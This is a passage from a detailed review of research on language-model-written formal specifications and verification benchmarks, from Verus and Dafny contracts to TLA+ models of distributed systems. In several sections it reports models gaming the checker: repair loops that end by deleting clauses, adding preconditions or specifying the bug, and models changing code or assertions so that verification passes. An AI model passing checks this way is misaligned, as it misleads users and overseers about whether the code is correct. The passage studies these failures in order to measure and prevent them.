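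They therefore gave the models the easier task of proving that a specification accepts the right output for individual test inputs, about 756 per problem. The best prover, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, completed the proof for the first test for 76 per cent of the human specifications, but for all the tests for only 30 per cent. Experts had written and cross-checked these specifications, so it is unlikely that 70 per cent of them were wrong. Yang and colleagues examined failed attempts and found that some provers misjudged which steps remained to be proved or ran out of memory on large numbers.

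A further experiment separated failures caused by the specifications from failures caused by the proofs. Six models each wrote specifications and then tried to prove the test cases for them. On average, 7.8 per cent of the specifications passed every test. This average rose by 3.05 percentage points when Gemini wrote the proofs for the same specifications, and by 5.08 points when each model instead wrote proofs for the human specifications.

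Only the 3.05 points measure how far weak provers understated quality. The 5.08 points come from better specifications, partly because many of the models' own specifications did not compile. Gains also varied widely around the average. Gemini could gain nothing because it was itself the replacement, while GPT-5's share rose from 7.3 to 15.2 per cent without any change to its specifications. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger provers should reduce the error.

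A weak prover can also make specifications look stricter than they are. Yang and colleagues tested each specification on ten wrong outputs, and failed it only if Gemini could prove that it accepted one of them. No specification that had passed the earlier tests failed this one. They conclude that specifications precise enough to pass many tests usually reject wrong behaviour too. But Gemini often failed to prove that a specification accepted a right output, so it may also have failed to prove that some specifications accepted wrong ones.

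The last test by Yang and colleagues is directly relevant to the contracts that VerusEval flagged because of failed proofs. For 29 problems, both a human and a model specification had passed all the tests. Gemini proved nine of these pairs equivalent and proved only one direction of equivalence for three more. When Yang and colleagues read those three pairs themselves, they found all three equivalent. Three pairs are too few to estimate how often this happens, and they don't show whether the 17 pairs for which Gemini proved neither direction are equivalent.

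### Test cases as a substitute

Test cases avoid some of this difficulty because each proof concerns specific values. In VerusEval, the test cases rejected 23.6 per cent of the accepted contracts. Another 4,749 contracts passed every available case, but Verus proved only 63.2 per cent of these equivalent to the reference. The rest include contracts that differ from the reference and equivalent ones that Verus failed to prove, so Wang and colleagues ran an experiment in which they knew the differences in advance.

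They started with 395 contracts that were equivalent to their references and passed all their test cases. Then they altered one side of each contract, for example by deleting a clause or changing n ≥ 0 to n > 0. They kept an altered contract only if Verus still accepted it and could confirm that its meaning had changed. A pass rate would count all 943 of the resulting contracts as successes. The test cases caught 771 of them, or 81.8 per cent:

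| Alteration | Contracts | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition allows fewer inputs | 394 | 391 |
| Precondition allows more inputs | 62 | 46 |
| Postcondition guarantees less | 415 | 334 |
| Postcondition guarantees more | 72 | 0 |

The contract became weaker in the first and third rows, where the cases caught 725 of 809 contracts, or about 90 per cent. They caught none of the contracts with an extra guarantee, because the program satisfies that guarantee and so no correct output from it can contradict the contract.

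Most of the other misses happened simply because the test suite lacked the right case. In one task, the altered contract no longer required N to be greater than 0. An invalid input with N = 0 should have exposed the change, but every invalid input in the suite also broke another clause, such as the rule that N must equal the length of the array, so the contract still rejected them all. Wang and colleagues recommend that each invalid input break a different clause and that each wrong output violate a different guarantee.

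The 81.8 per cent figure applies to this mix of alterations and may not hold for the mistakes that models make. For instance, extra guarantees are rare in the sample because Verus rejects most of them when the program is unchanged.

### An AI judge as a substitute

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read each file and score from 0 to 1 how well the contract matched the program. Accepted files received a mean of 0.93, although Verus proved only 46.8 per cent of their contracts equivalent to the reference. When the judge compared the contract with the reference instead of the program, the mean fell to 0.78. The scores are not percentages of correct contracts, so the gap between 0.93 and 46.8 per cent doesn't measure the judge's error. But because accepted files average close to the maximum, the scores leave little room to distinguish good contracts from mediocre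 ones.

The judge was still somewhat useful. It gave files that failed at the proof a mean score of 0.74. It also gave AutoVerus's contracts with GPT-4o a much lower mean than StarVerus's, 0.78 against 0.94, although AutoVerus had the higher pass rate. An AI judge can therefore help find problems in contracts that the verifier accepts, but a high score does not prove that a contract is good.

### Faults in the reference contracts

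The comparison and the test cases both depend on the reference contract. If the reference is weak, a better contract will look wrong and an equally weak one will look right. Seventeen of the accepted contracts that VerusEval flagged as vacuous were equivalent to their references, so those references were vacuous too.

Some of the weakness came from older benchmarks. More than half of the 762 tasks come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which translated many specifications from one language to another. Translation can preserve gaps in a specification. For example, the specification for convolution, an operation that combines two lists of numbers into a third, requires only that the result have the right length, so a list of zeros of that length passes.

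Wang and colleagues used the generated contracts to look for faulty references. One signal of a fault was that several models had independently written a stronger guarantee than the reference. The signals flagged 61 references, and two judges and an expert reviewed these and labelled 36 as candidate defects. Of the 36, twenty lacked a guarantee, seven contained an incorrect constraint, six were vacuous, and three concerned a property that Verus contracts cannot express.

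Wang and colleagues chose the 61 references because they looked suspicious, so the 36 found defective can't be used to estimate how common such defects are. If the labels are right, at least 4.7 per cent of all 762 references are defective, but nobody has reviewed the other 701. The reviewers compared each reference with its program, so they could have missed cases where both depart from what the task required.

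A single faulty reference contract can distort the results. The function `min_array` returns the smallest element of an array, but its reference contract did not require the result to be an element of the array, the same gap as in contract 1 for max. Verus had accepted 11 generated contracts for the task, from five models. All 11 included the missing requirement, so they guaranteed more than the reference did and failed the comparison. After Wang and colleagues added the requirement to the reference, Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent to it. The eleventh failed only because the comparison included empty arrays.

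They selected this single repair as an illustration, but the pattern is common. Of the 3,765 contracts that failed the comparison, Verus proved 1,599 (42.5 per cent) at least as strong as the reference. Some of these may be too strict, since a reference can deliberately allow more than one result, such as either of two equally short lists. Others may be better than the reference.

Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, worked out which side was at fault in a similar comparison. They built a system that writes specifications in Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. They compared its output with 188 reference specifications from a benchmark that Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Verina*, had assembled with careful quality control. An AI prover showed that 150 pairs were equivalent. Feng and colleagues read the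 other 38 themselves:

| Reason the pair was not proved equivalent | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Fault in the reference | 16 |
| Harmless difference in the precondition | 14 |
| Ambiguous task description | 3 |
| Generated specification too strict or wrong | 5 |

The reference was faulty three times as often as the generated specification. Feng and colleagues were judging their own system, but the benchmark's maintainers confirmed and fixed 15 of the 16 faults. The result may not carry over to VerusEval, because their system had tested and revised its specifications before the comparison.

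### Random tests of a specification

Feng and colleagues found most of the faulty references by property-based testing, in which a tool generates random values and looks for one that violates a stated property. Programmers have used the technique since 2000 to test programs against specifications they trust. Here the specification is what needs testing, and the trusted material is a set of inputs with their intended outputs. For each pair, the tool checks three properties:

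1. The precondition allows the input.
2. The postcondition accepts the intended output.
3. The postcondition rejects every other output.

The third property covers too many outputs to check every one, so the tool looks for a counterexample. Random outputs rarely help, because most are so far from correct that even a weak postcondition rejects them. The tool also tries mutants of the intended output, made for example by adding 1 to a number or deleting an element from a list.

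Feng (2026), in the blog post *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, describes one such fault in Verina. The function searches a sorted array for a given number and returns its last position, or −1 if the number is absent. The reference postcondition has two parts:

- If the result is 0 or more, the element at that position is the number, and it does not occur later.
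- If the result is −1, the number does not occur at all.

A result of −2 satisfies both parts for any array, because neither part applies to it. The specification also accepts a wrong result of 0 when someone searches an empty array for the number 0. Position 0 does not exist, but Lean returns a default value for reads past the end of an array. For integers, that default is 0, so the number counts as found. Requiring the result to lie between −1 and the last position fixes both errors.

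CLEVER, a second Lean benchmark, also contained a faulty specification. The function converts a number to binary and puts "db" at each end, so the right output for 0 is "db0db", but the specification also accepts "db/db". It turns characters into digits by subtracting the character code of "0", and Lean's subtraction on natural numbers returns 0 instead of a negative number. The code of "/" is just below that of "0", so both characters count as the digit 0. Random strings would almost never expose this fault because they rarely begin and end with "db", but changing one character of the right answer quickly produces the counterexample.

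Random testing found 13 faulty problems in Verina and 18 in CLEVER. One of the CLEVER faults was in a reference program that computed a running maximum starting from 0, so it gave wrong answers for lists that begin with a negative number. Feng and colleagues report the CLEVER result as 11.2 per cent of 161 specifications. But according to Feng's blog post, only 104 of these could be converted into a form the tool could test, so the faulty share of those tested was 17 per cent.

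Random testing found the 13 faults in Verina in nine minutes on a laptop, while the AI prover's equivalence checks took about eight hours. The prover helped find three more faults that random testing had missed. Random testing also caught two errors in the system's own specifications after a language model judge had approved them.

Its main limitation is that the third property assumes each input has only one right output, which is false for many tasks. When a program splits a list into small and large numbers, for instance, the order within each part may not matter, and a good specification then fails the test. Random testing also depends on the supplied examples. Three of the system's specifications were too strict in unusual cases, but they passed the tests because no example covered such a case.

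Lean benchmarks for mathematics have similar faults. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) used automatic checks for vacuous and false statements in theorem-proving benchmarks. It found that these tools could not detect many defects, because recognising them requires understanding what the statement was supposed to mean.

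## Repair loops and training that stop when the checker accepts

Many systems use the checker's verdict in a repair loop as well as in the final evaluation. The loop sends the checker's error messages back to the language model, which revises the specification until the checker reports no error or the attempts run out. Some of these systems also use the verdict as the reward in training.

Take the faulty version of max that always returns a, and give it contract 2, which requires the result to be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. The verifier can't prove r ≥ b and reports that clause. Any of these revisions removes the error:

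- Correct the program so that it returns the larger number.
- Delete the clause r ≥ b.
- Add the precondition a ≥ b.
- Replace the whole postcondition with r = a.

Only correcting the program gives users what they wanted. Deleting the clause or adding the precondition leaves a weak contract, and the postcondition r = a specifies the bug as the intended behaviour. The loop ends after any of the four revisions, so it favours whichever one passes the checker most easily. The shortcuts also work when the program is correct and the clause is merely hard to prove.

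### A theorem about reaching acceptance

A theorem from December 2025, known as the 4/δ bound, bounds the expected number of attempts in such a loop. It treats the work as four stages in sequence, from writing the code to the solver's proof. If each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability at least δ, whatever happened before, one stage takes at most 1/δ attempts on average, and all four take at most 4/δ. If δ is 0.2, the loop is certain to reach acceptance eventually, after at most 20 attempts on average.

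The bound is useful for planning a budget, but it counts shortcuts as successes. Suppose each attempt at the last stage has a 10 per cent chance of being a real repair and a 30 per cent chance of deleting the troublesome clause. If the checker accepts only real repairs, the loop takes 10 attempts on average. If it also accepts deletions, the average falls to 2.5, but three out of four runs end with a contract that is missing the clause.

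These percentages are invented. Experiments are needed to find out how often models take such shortcuts, and the most direct ones give the model incorrect code.

### Specifications for faulty code

Most studies of specification writing start from correct programs, but in practice people verify a program because they don't yet know whether it is correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind VerusEval, recreated that situation in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* They took 500 programming-contest problems, with 500 correct and 903 incorrect C solutions written by human programmers. They gave three models the problem description and one solution, with no hint that the code might be wrong, and the models wrote specifications in ACSL for the Frama-C verifier.

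A faulty program must fail against a correct specification, so if the checker accepts it, the specification is either weak or misled. A weak specification, such as r ≥ a for the program that always returns a, requires too little to expose the bug. A misled specification, such as r = a, describes what the faulty code does. Adding clauses can fix a weak specification, but a misled one may already determine every output, and it will reject the corrected program.

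| Model | Valid specifications for the 903 faulty programs | Accepted | Misled | Weak | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 83 | 48 | 35 | 222 |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 33 | 27 | 6 | 235 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 69 | 36 | 33 | 219 |

Frama-C accepted 185 specifications of faulty programs, of which 111 were misled and 74 weak. It accepted 7 per cent of all attempts on faulty programs, compared with 18 per cent on correct ones. If half the programs in a project were faulty and these rates held, about 27 per cent of acceptances would be for faulty code. For GPT-5.5 alone, the figure would be about 13 per cent.

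The rate of false acceptance is low partly because Frama-C can prove little about complicated programs. For faulty programs without branches, it accepted 60 of 210 valid specifications. For programs with nested loops, it accepted 5 of 424 when the program was faulty and only 6 of 230 when it was correct. Most of the rejections therefore happen because the proofs are difficult, and better provers could make false acceptances more common.

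The split between misled and weak specifications is less certain than their total. Wang, Chen and colleagues assigned the labels by running each faulty program on up to 40 tests while a tool checked the specification. A verified program satisfies its postcondition on every input its precondition allows, so the tool should normally report a violation only when a test input doesn't meet the precondition. The labels may therefore depend partly on how narrow the precondition is. In a sample of 150 specifications that people classified, misled ones also outnumbered weak ones, 48 to 27, so misled ones are probably the more common kind.

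The code strongly influences the specifications because copying it is an easy way to pass. On the correct programs, the three models' combined pass rate was 22.7 per cent when they were given only the code and 18.5 per cent when they were also given the problem description. One problem defines a diamond of cells that grows at each step by adding every cell that touches it. The program correctly returns the number of cells as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 had only the code, it required the result to equal that formula, and Frama-C proved it immediately. With the description as well, GPT-5.5 wrote out the step-by-step definition, and the solvers couldn't prove that the definition matched the formula.

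The checker rejected the specification that states the task and accepted the one that repeats the program. If the programmer had written 2n(n + 1) + 1 by mistake, a contract made the same way would also pass.

The team built a loop called RULER to try to avoid this. The model first works out the contract from the description alone and only then sees the code. A language model judge then reads each verifier report and decides whether to continue, so the loop can stop at a specification that Frama-C rejects. With RULER, the number of correct specifications for faulty programs rose from 676 to 799 out of 2,709.

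The gain from repair did not extend to GPT-5.5. Its correct specifications fell from 256 to 251 over the repair rounds, although its valid ones rose from 727 to 846. Its share of correct specifications peaked after one round and then declined. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can't detect when a specification already matches the requirement, and that further repair may bring it closer to the faulty code. A net loss of five could be chance. But on correct programs, the same rounds raised GPT-5.5's accepted specifications from 110 to 166, so the feedback clearly helped only where the code was right.

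HoarePrompt, an informal method, was better at telling correct programs from faulty ones. It has a language model describe in ordinary language what holds at each point in a program, then judge whether the program meets the requirement. On 557 of the programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 approved 87.5 per cent of the correct ones and 6.4 per cent of the faulty ones. With the basic prompt for formal specifications, the same model got only about 25 per cent of the correct programs through Frama-C.

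### Changing the code or the claim

A model can also leave the specification alone and change what the verifier checks it against. The Java study found that 5.6 per cent of accepted specifications came with altered code. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such changes inflate success rates on 630 C programs. Each program contains an assertion, a claim about the program's state at a particular line, and the model has to add the contracts and loop invariants needed to prove it. An empty specification usually doesn't help to prove the assertion.

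The benchmark separates 270 older programs from 360 that the team took from a 2025 verification competition. Models may have seen the older ones in training, which could raise their scores for reasons unrelated to skill. Xu and colleagues counted a success only if the code was unchanged and every original assertion was still there. The table gives average success rates for a single attempt:

| Models and programs | Before excluding changes | After |
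|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning, older programs | 23.7% | 17.9% |
| Without reasoning, newer programs | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| With reasoning, older programs | 38.1% | 30.8% |
| With reasoning, newer programs | 12.4% | 10.2% |

Xu and colleagues summarise the effect as a relative drop of about 20 per cent, but the drop varied enough between models to change their ranking. With 32 attempts per program on the newer set, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on 23.1 per cent of programs before the exclusion and an early version of DeepSeek-V3 on 9.7 per cent. After the exclusion, Llama succeeded on 2.8 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 on 5.0 per cent.

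Some of the excluded changes were harmless. One model turned a variable into a named constant, which didn't affect the result. Another changed an assertion that every element of an array is 0, replacing the 0 with an expression that equals 1 at positions above about 16 million and 0 elsewhere. The array has fewer than 100,000 elements, so the new claim is equivalent to the old one, but the prover no longer had to establish that the 1 never occurs. The 20 per cent therefore measures how often models broke the rules of the task, and the share of successes that were wrong is lower.

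The code comparison could also miss a false precondition on the program's main function. Such a precondition would make every assertion in main provable without changing the code or the assertions. Nothing in the program calls main, so the precondition would never be checked at a call.

When the goal is fixed, a loop with verifier feedback can find proofs that repeated sampling misses. Xu and colleagues also ran AutoSpec, one of the approaches in the Java study. It uses the verifier to filter out invalid specifications. On the newer programs, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 57.5 per cent with five rounds of AutoSpec, compared with 25.8 per cent with five independent attempts.

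### One pipeline for code and specification

A model that writes both a program and its specification also determines how much there is to prove. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined a pipeline that Li, Zetzsche and Somayajula published in 2025. When a user asks for a Python program, a language model first writes it in Dafny, and a compiler translates it into Python once Dafny accepts it. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on each HumanEval problem.

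Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the 1,640 programs, but 94.7 per cent of those accepted had no postcondition. The likely cause is the worked example in the prompt. It has no postcondition either, and it puts the expected results in statements that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The code was mostly good, since 92.6 per cent of the programs passed the benchmark's basic tests. But acceptance established little more than that the programs terminate and avoid certain errors, such as reading past the end of an array.

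The study's headline figure is that only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs had a postcondition that refers to a definition in a separate specification file. Such a reference is a convention of the team's own system and a poor test of a contract's content. Contract 2 for max would fail the test because it states its conditions directly, while a postcondition that refers to an always-true definition would pass. Vempaty and colleagues warn that failing the test doesn't show that a contract is vacuous. The safer figure is 5.3 per cent, the share of accepted programs that had any postcondition.

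The team's own system, VCG, applies the reference test inside its repair loop, so every component it delivers as verified has passed both Dafny and the test. Yet 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11.5 per cent) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8 per cent) on a harder one. Errors in translation or in the tests could explain some of these failures. Another likely cause is a specification that omits or misstates part of the task, because a model that misreads the task can make the same mistake in the code and the specification.

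Many specifications were inadequate even when the program was correct. On the harder benchmark, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (40.7 per cent) also passed a set of checks that included whether the precondition was correct and whether the postcondition accepted correct outputs and rejected incorrect ones.

### Errors that more rounds leave in place

Each round of a repair loop removes errors that some check reveals and leaves the others, so the errors that survive many rounds are mostly ones the checks can't detect. People who rely on loops often expect errors to surface eventually, in tests or in use, and to be fixed then, but that works only for errors that some check reveals. A second automatic check helps only if it can detect errors that the first one misses. An explanation from the model that wrote the code isn't independent evidence that the code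 is correct.

People are also more likely to investigate a disappointing result than a pleasing one, so a false acceptance gets less scrutiny than a false rejection. One response is to require someone who knows what the program is for to read and understand the code, but this is slow and gets harder as models write more code. The other is to add a test for the quality the checker doesn't test to the repair loop or the training itself.

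### Training on rejected wrong outputs

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, did this for reinforcement learning. The model receives a Dafny program without its specification and writes eight candidate answers. A formula scores each one, and training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The score is the sum of four parts, and each part counts only if the earlier steps succeeded:

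| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| The answer contains a Dafny program | 0.05 |
| The program compiles | 0.15 |
| Dafny verifies it | 0.30 |
| The specification rejects wrong outputs | 0.50 × share rejected |

To obtain the wrong outputs, the system has a language model propose inputs, runs the original program on them, and then has a language model suggest plausible wrong results. For example, one program returns the largest element of an array of natural numbers, or −1 if the array is empty. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the right output is 5 and the wrong ones are 14, 100 and 3. For the empty array, the wrong output is 99.

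Suppose a contract excludes empty arrays and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. It rejects only the 3, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.625. A second contract allows empty arrays and requires the result for any other array to be one of its elements and at least as large as all of them. It rejects 14, 100 and 3 and scores 0.875. It still accepts 99 for the empty array, so its score could be higher. If acceptance were the only goal, both contracts would score 0.5.

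A vacuous contract, such as `ensures true` or `requires false`, would also score 0.5, more than the 0.2 for a serious attempt that compiles but fails at the proof. Huang and colleagues therefore give such contracts zero. They also give zero for changing the program or for using `assume`, a statement that makes Dafny accept a claim without proof.

The team trained four small models and tested them on 232 programs from a different source. With eight attempts per program, the largest model's pass rate rose from 11.2 to 16.8 per cent, and the share of wrong outputs that its specifications rejected rose from 21.4 to 27.0 per cent. (The abstract reports these as relative gains of 50 and 26 per cent.) The rejection figure uses the same kind of test as the reward. A more independent measure, the share of specifications that Dafny could prove at least as strong as the dataset's reference, rose from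 6.5 to 9.1 per cent.

Stronger contracts may have raised the pass rate because many of the test programs contain several functions. When one function calls another, Dafny uses only the called function's contract to verify the caller. If the contract for max guarantees only that the result is no smaller than the inputs, Dafny can't verify a caller that needs the result to be one of those inputs. Some weak contracts therefore make these programs fail verification, which can't happen with the isolated functions in most benchmarks.

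Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the reward in turn, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, its specifications rejected 17.8 per cent of wrong outputs on a single attempt. Training with the full reward raised this to 22.2 per cent, and training with a reward that left out the wrong outputs raised it to 19.1 per cent. Training on acceptance therefore helped less, but it did not make the specifications emptier, so this result is not an example of Goodhart's law. Removing the requirement that Dafny verify the program raised the figure to 29.4 per cent, but Dafny then verified fewer programs than before training. A contract can easily reject wrong outputs if the program does not have to satisfy it.

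Another comparison shows the effect of a reward that stops too early, giving full credit once a contract is provably at least as strong as the reference. One program searches a list and reports whether an item is there. Its reference contract says only that if the answer is "found", the item is in the list, so a program that always answers "not found" would pass. This contract rejects 2 of 8 wrong outputs. A model trained with the early-stopping reward added that the answer must be "found" if the item comes first. Its contract earned full credit and rejected 5. The SpecRL model's contract required "found" wherever the item appeared in the list, and rejected all 8.

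SpecRL addresses weak specifications but not those misled by a bug in the given program. It runs the program and treats the outputs as correct, so a buggy program's wrong answers count as correct too. The actual correct answer could even be among the outputs that the specification is supposed to reject.

### Loops with a better stopping rule

Tests written by people can supply information about intent that the code lacks. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, used such tests in a repair loop for 110 Dafny programs. Each program came with a short description and test cases with expected results. Dafny has to prove each expected result using only the method's contract, not its body. It can't prove any of them from `ensures true`, so an empty contract can't end the loop.

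In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a contract for a search that returns a position, or −1 if the value is absent. The contract allowed results below −1, the same gap that random testing exposed in Verina. Dafny accepted the method body but couldn't prove any of the tests, so the loop continued.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced accepted answers for 108 programs (98.2 per cent) within eight attempts. Faria and colleagues then compared the contracts for all 110 programs with expert ones by hand, and judged 106 (96.4 per cent) logically equivalent. This comparison assessed the contracts' content, which a pass rate does not. The four exceptions all followed the code where it was more specific or more permissive than the description. Three allowed inputs that the description excluded, such as empty arrays. The fourth required the search to return the first match, although the description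 allowed any match.

Tests that are supposed to fail can catch such cases. For the array [3, 2, 1, 3] and the value 3, the description allows position 0 or position 3, so a test asserting that the answer is 0 should fail. If Dafny can prove the assertion, the contract is stricter than the description. With tests of this kind, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four contracts.

It is less clear how much the tests in the stopping rule contributed to the good result. Of the 165 failed attempts that Faria and colleagues examined, only 7 had a body that verified but a postcondition too weak for the tests. A loop without the tests would have stopped at those seven. The models also saw the tests and the description in the prompt, which may have steered them to good contracts from the start. All the programs were correct and fairly small, so the study doesn't show whether the method would prevent faulty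 code from leading models to write wrong specifications.

*SpecLoop* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for hardware designs written in a language such as Verilog. The specification is a structured English document. One call to a language model writes it from the design, and another call rebuilds the design from the document alone. An equivalence checker then compares the rebuilt design with the original. If they differ, the model receives an example of the difference and revises the document. A document that omits too much will rarely lead to an equivalent design, so the loop tends to reject weak specifications that a verifier would accept.

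One of the designs counts from 0 to 999 and has a reset signal that takes effect at the next clock tick. The model's first document described the reset as immediate. The rebuilt design behaved that way, the checker found a moment when the two counters differed, and the model corrected the document.

Chang and colleagues scored the final documents by having a stronger model, GPT-5 Codex, rebuild each design and then running the benchmark's tests on the result. On a set of small designs, DeepSeek-V3.1's score rose from 0.865 with a single attempt to 0.940 with the loop. Across six models and two benchmarks, the loop with full feedback beat a single attempt in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other, though some gains were within the variation between runs.

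The reconstruction check also has weaknesses. The model that rebuilds the design may itself cause a failure. The prompt instructs the writer to leave the document unchanged and stop in that case, but the writer has to diagnose the cause itself and may revise a good document if it gets this wrong. The equivalence checker also searches only to a fixed depth. A document that paraphrases the code line by line would pass but explain little. The prompt forbids Verilog code in the document, but this only partly prevents the problem. The loop also treats the original design as correct. If the engineers had wanted the counter to reset immediately, the first document would have described their intention correctly, and the loop would have rewritten it to match the bug.

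## TLA+ models of real systems: high scores and few bugs found

A contract describes one call of one function, but many serious bugs in databases and operating systems arise from the order in which several computers or threads act. Engineers often look for these bugs with TLA+, a specification language designed by Leslie Lamport. A TLA+ specification consists of a model of the system and invariants, which are conditions that should always hold. The model lists the system's variables, their starting values, and the actions that can change them, each in one indivisible step. A model checker called TLC searches the model for states that break the invariants.

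A TLA+ model needs the right step size as well as the right logic. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) includes a small model of a lock from the operating system Asterinas. The lock lets only one thread at a time use some shared data. The model has three actions: a thread asks for the lock, takes it if it is free (and otherwise keeps trying), and later releases it. With two threads, the model can reach 14 states, and the threads never both hold the lock. If the model instead split the second action into checking whether the lock is free and then taking it, both threads could check before either took the lock, and TLC would report that both can hold it. This would be a false alarm, because the real lock checks and takes in a single machine operation.

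A specification also has to describe the right system. Etcd is a database that runs on several servers, which use a published protocol called Raft to agree on a shared log of changes. *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?*, a 2026 article for SIGOPS, the ACM's operating-systems group, reports that the SysMoBench team once asked the language model Claude for a TLA+ specification of etcd's version of Raft. The result passed the syntax check and ran in TLC, but it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper, with very little specific to etcd. TLC checks the invariants against the model rather than the code, so a model of the textbook protocol passes as easily as a model of the real system.

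### Four levels of checks

SysMoBench is a benchmark that tries to tell the two apart. It covers eleven systems, from a 175-line queue to the 5,360 lines that elect a leader in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other servers. It scores a specification at four levels:

| Level | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Does the specification parse? | 100% if it does, otherwise at most 50% for actions that parse on their own |
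| Runtime | Can TLC run it? | Share of the model's actions that TLC reaches without an error |
| Conformance | Does it agree with recorded executions? | Share of the code's recorded actions that the model matches |
| Invariants | Do the required properties hold? | Share of the properties for which TLC finds no violation |

A specification reaches the last two levels only if it parses and runs. People write the invariants in advance, and a language model only translates them to use the variable names of the specification under test. Each task also lists which actions to model and which to leave out.

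To test conformance, engineers add logging to the real system, run it, and record a trace of its actions and states. Trace validation checks whether the model can follow the whole trace. It stops at the first step the model cannot make, so it gives no information about later steps. The team now uses transition validation, which cuts the trace into one-step windows, each containing the state before, the action, and the state after. TLC checks whether the model's version of the action can lead from the first state to the second, which gives a separate pass rate for every action.

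Claude Sonnet's model of the ZooKeeper election contained two errors that this method can locate. In the real code, each server stores one vote per sender. If server B votes for itself and later for C, the new vote replaces the old one. The model kept both votes, so it reached states and vote counts that never occur in ZooKeeper. The second error made the model too restrictive. When a real server in election round 1 receives a message from round 2, it moves to round 2 and then processes the message. In the model, a server accepted only messages from its own round or earlier ones, which ruled out a step that real elections routinely take.

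Transition validation covers only what the traces contain. In one run, the system never performed a certain lock operation, so that operation had no windows and no pass rate. A model can also fail conformance without being wrong, for example if it merges two steps that the log records separately.

The invariant level is easier to pass with a poor model. In the 2025 tests, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 translated etcd's code statement by statement. Its model satisfied 92 per cent of the supplied invariants but matched only 15 per cent of the code's actions. A model can satisfy an invariant by doing too little. For example, if no server can ever win an election, no two servers can win the same one, so the invariant holds vacuously, as any postcondition does after `requires false`.

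Newer language models still have trouble with the last two levels. According to the SIGOPS article, the leading models score almost perfectly on syntax but average only about 46 per cent on conformance and 41 per cent on invariants. Scores on invariants range widely, from 16 to 81 per cent.

A poor model can still reveal a bug in a part of the system that it models correctly. Cheng, Tang and colleagues had AI agents model older versions of five of the systems without hints about bugs, and TLC then found a documented bug in each. In one Asterinas lock, a thread that failed to get the lock released it anyway while another thread held it. In another, a waiting thread could miss its wake-up signal. Redis's version of Raft could return outdated data, an etcd election could fail because servers awaiting promotion couldn't vote, and a cluster running the Xline database could freeze after repeated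 crashes. The study does not report how many documented bugs the agents missed, so these results don't show how often such models find real bugs.

### Three agents on five systems

Largely the same researchers then built Specula, a set of AI agents that write a TLA+ specification from a system's code and use it to look for bugs. The agents collect invariants from the code, its documentation and past bug reports. They write a model, compare it with traces, use TLC to search it for violations, and try to reproduce each violation in the real system.

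*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares the Specula agent with two simpler ones on five systems, including the database MongoDB. All three agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and the same prompts. The plain agent was Claude Code without extra tools, and the other also had the official TLA+ tools for checking syntax and running TLC. The team also ran Specula with two weaker language models. SysMoBench needs human-checked invariants, so the team wrote them by hand for the five systems.

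| Agent | Conformance | Invariants | Overall score | Bugs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specula, Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62 | 0 |
| Agent with TLA+ tools, Opus 4.8 | 75% | 82% | 82% | 3 | 2 |
| Plain agent, Opus 4.8 | 70% | 84% | 81% | 2 | 5 |
| Specula, Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 90% | 93% | 10 | 6 |
| Specula, Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 17% | 47% | 0 | not given |

The overall score ranks all five in the same order as the number of bugs found, but it badly understates the differences. With Opus 4.8, Specula scored less than 20 points above the two simpler agents but found 21 times as many bugs as one and 31 times as many as the other. With Sonnet 4.6 instead, Specula scored 7 points lower and found only one-sixth as many bugs. Once a system reaches 100 per cent, its score can't rise even if the system improves.

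The simpler agents' seven false alarms all came from errors in their specifications of libspdm, a library for secure communication between hardware devices. In one case, the plain agent wrote an invariant that holds only if the software has verified a certificate, but the protocol doesn't guarantee this.

### How solid the bug count is

The bug counts don't measure recall, because nobody knows how many bugs the five systems contain. The 62 found could be most of them or a small part. The count also depends on how much the agents examined. Specula's results for the whole project include 82 bugs in the same five systems, probably because they cover additional runs.

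Specula had zero false alarms in the sense that its agents reproduced the violations in running code, but developers may still regard some of that behaviour as intended. Specula found 249 bugs across the 48 systems that the team has checked. The team had reported 89 of them, and developers had confirmed 68. The agents found about a fifth of the 249 while reading and modelling the code, before TLC ran, so not all of the bugs were found by model checking.

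Eight of the nine people who wrote the Specula paper had also worked on SysMoBench. The scores and the bug counts therefore both come from people with a stake in Specula, who also wrote the invariants used in the scoring.

Specula also cost 5 to 37 times as much as the plain agent, depending on the system. It averaged about $51 for each of the 19 modules it checked, or about $16 per bug. If the plain agent also ran once per module, its two bugs cost roughly $20 to $60 each, so Specula's advantage per dollar is far smaller than 31 to 1. The team did not test the agents on equal budgets, so it is unclear whether more runs of the plain agent would find new bugs or only the same two.

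### Why a small gap in scores goes with a large gap in bugs

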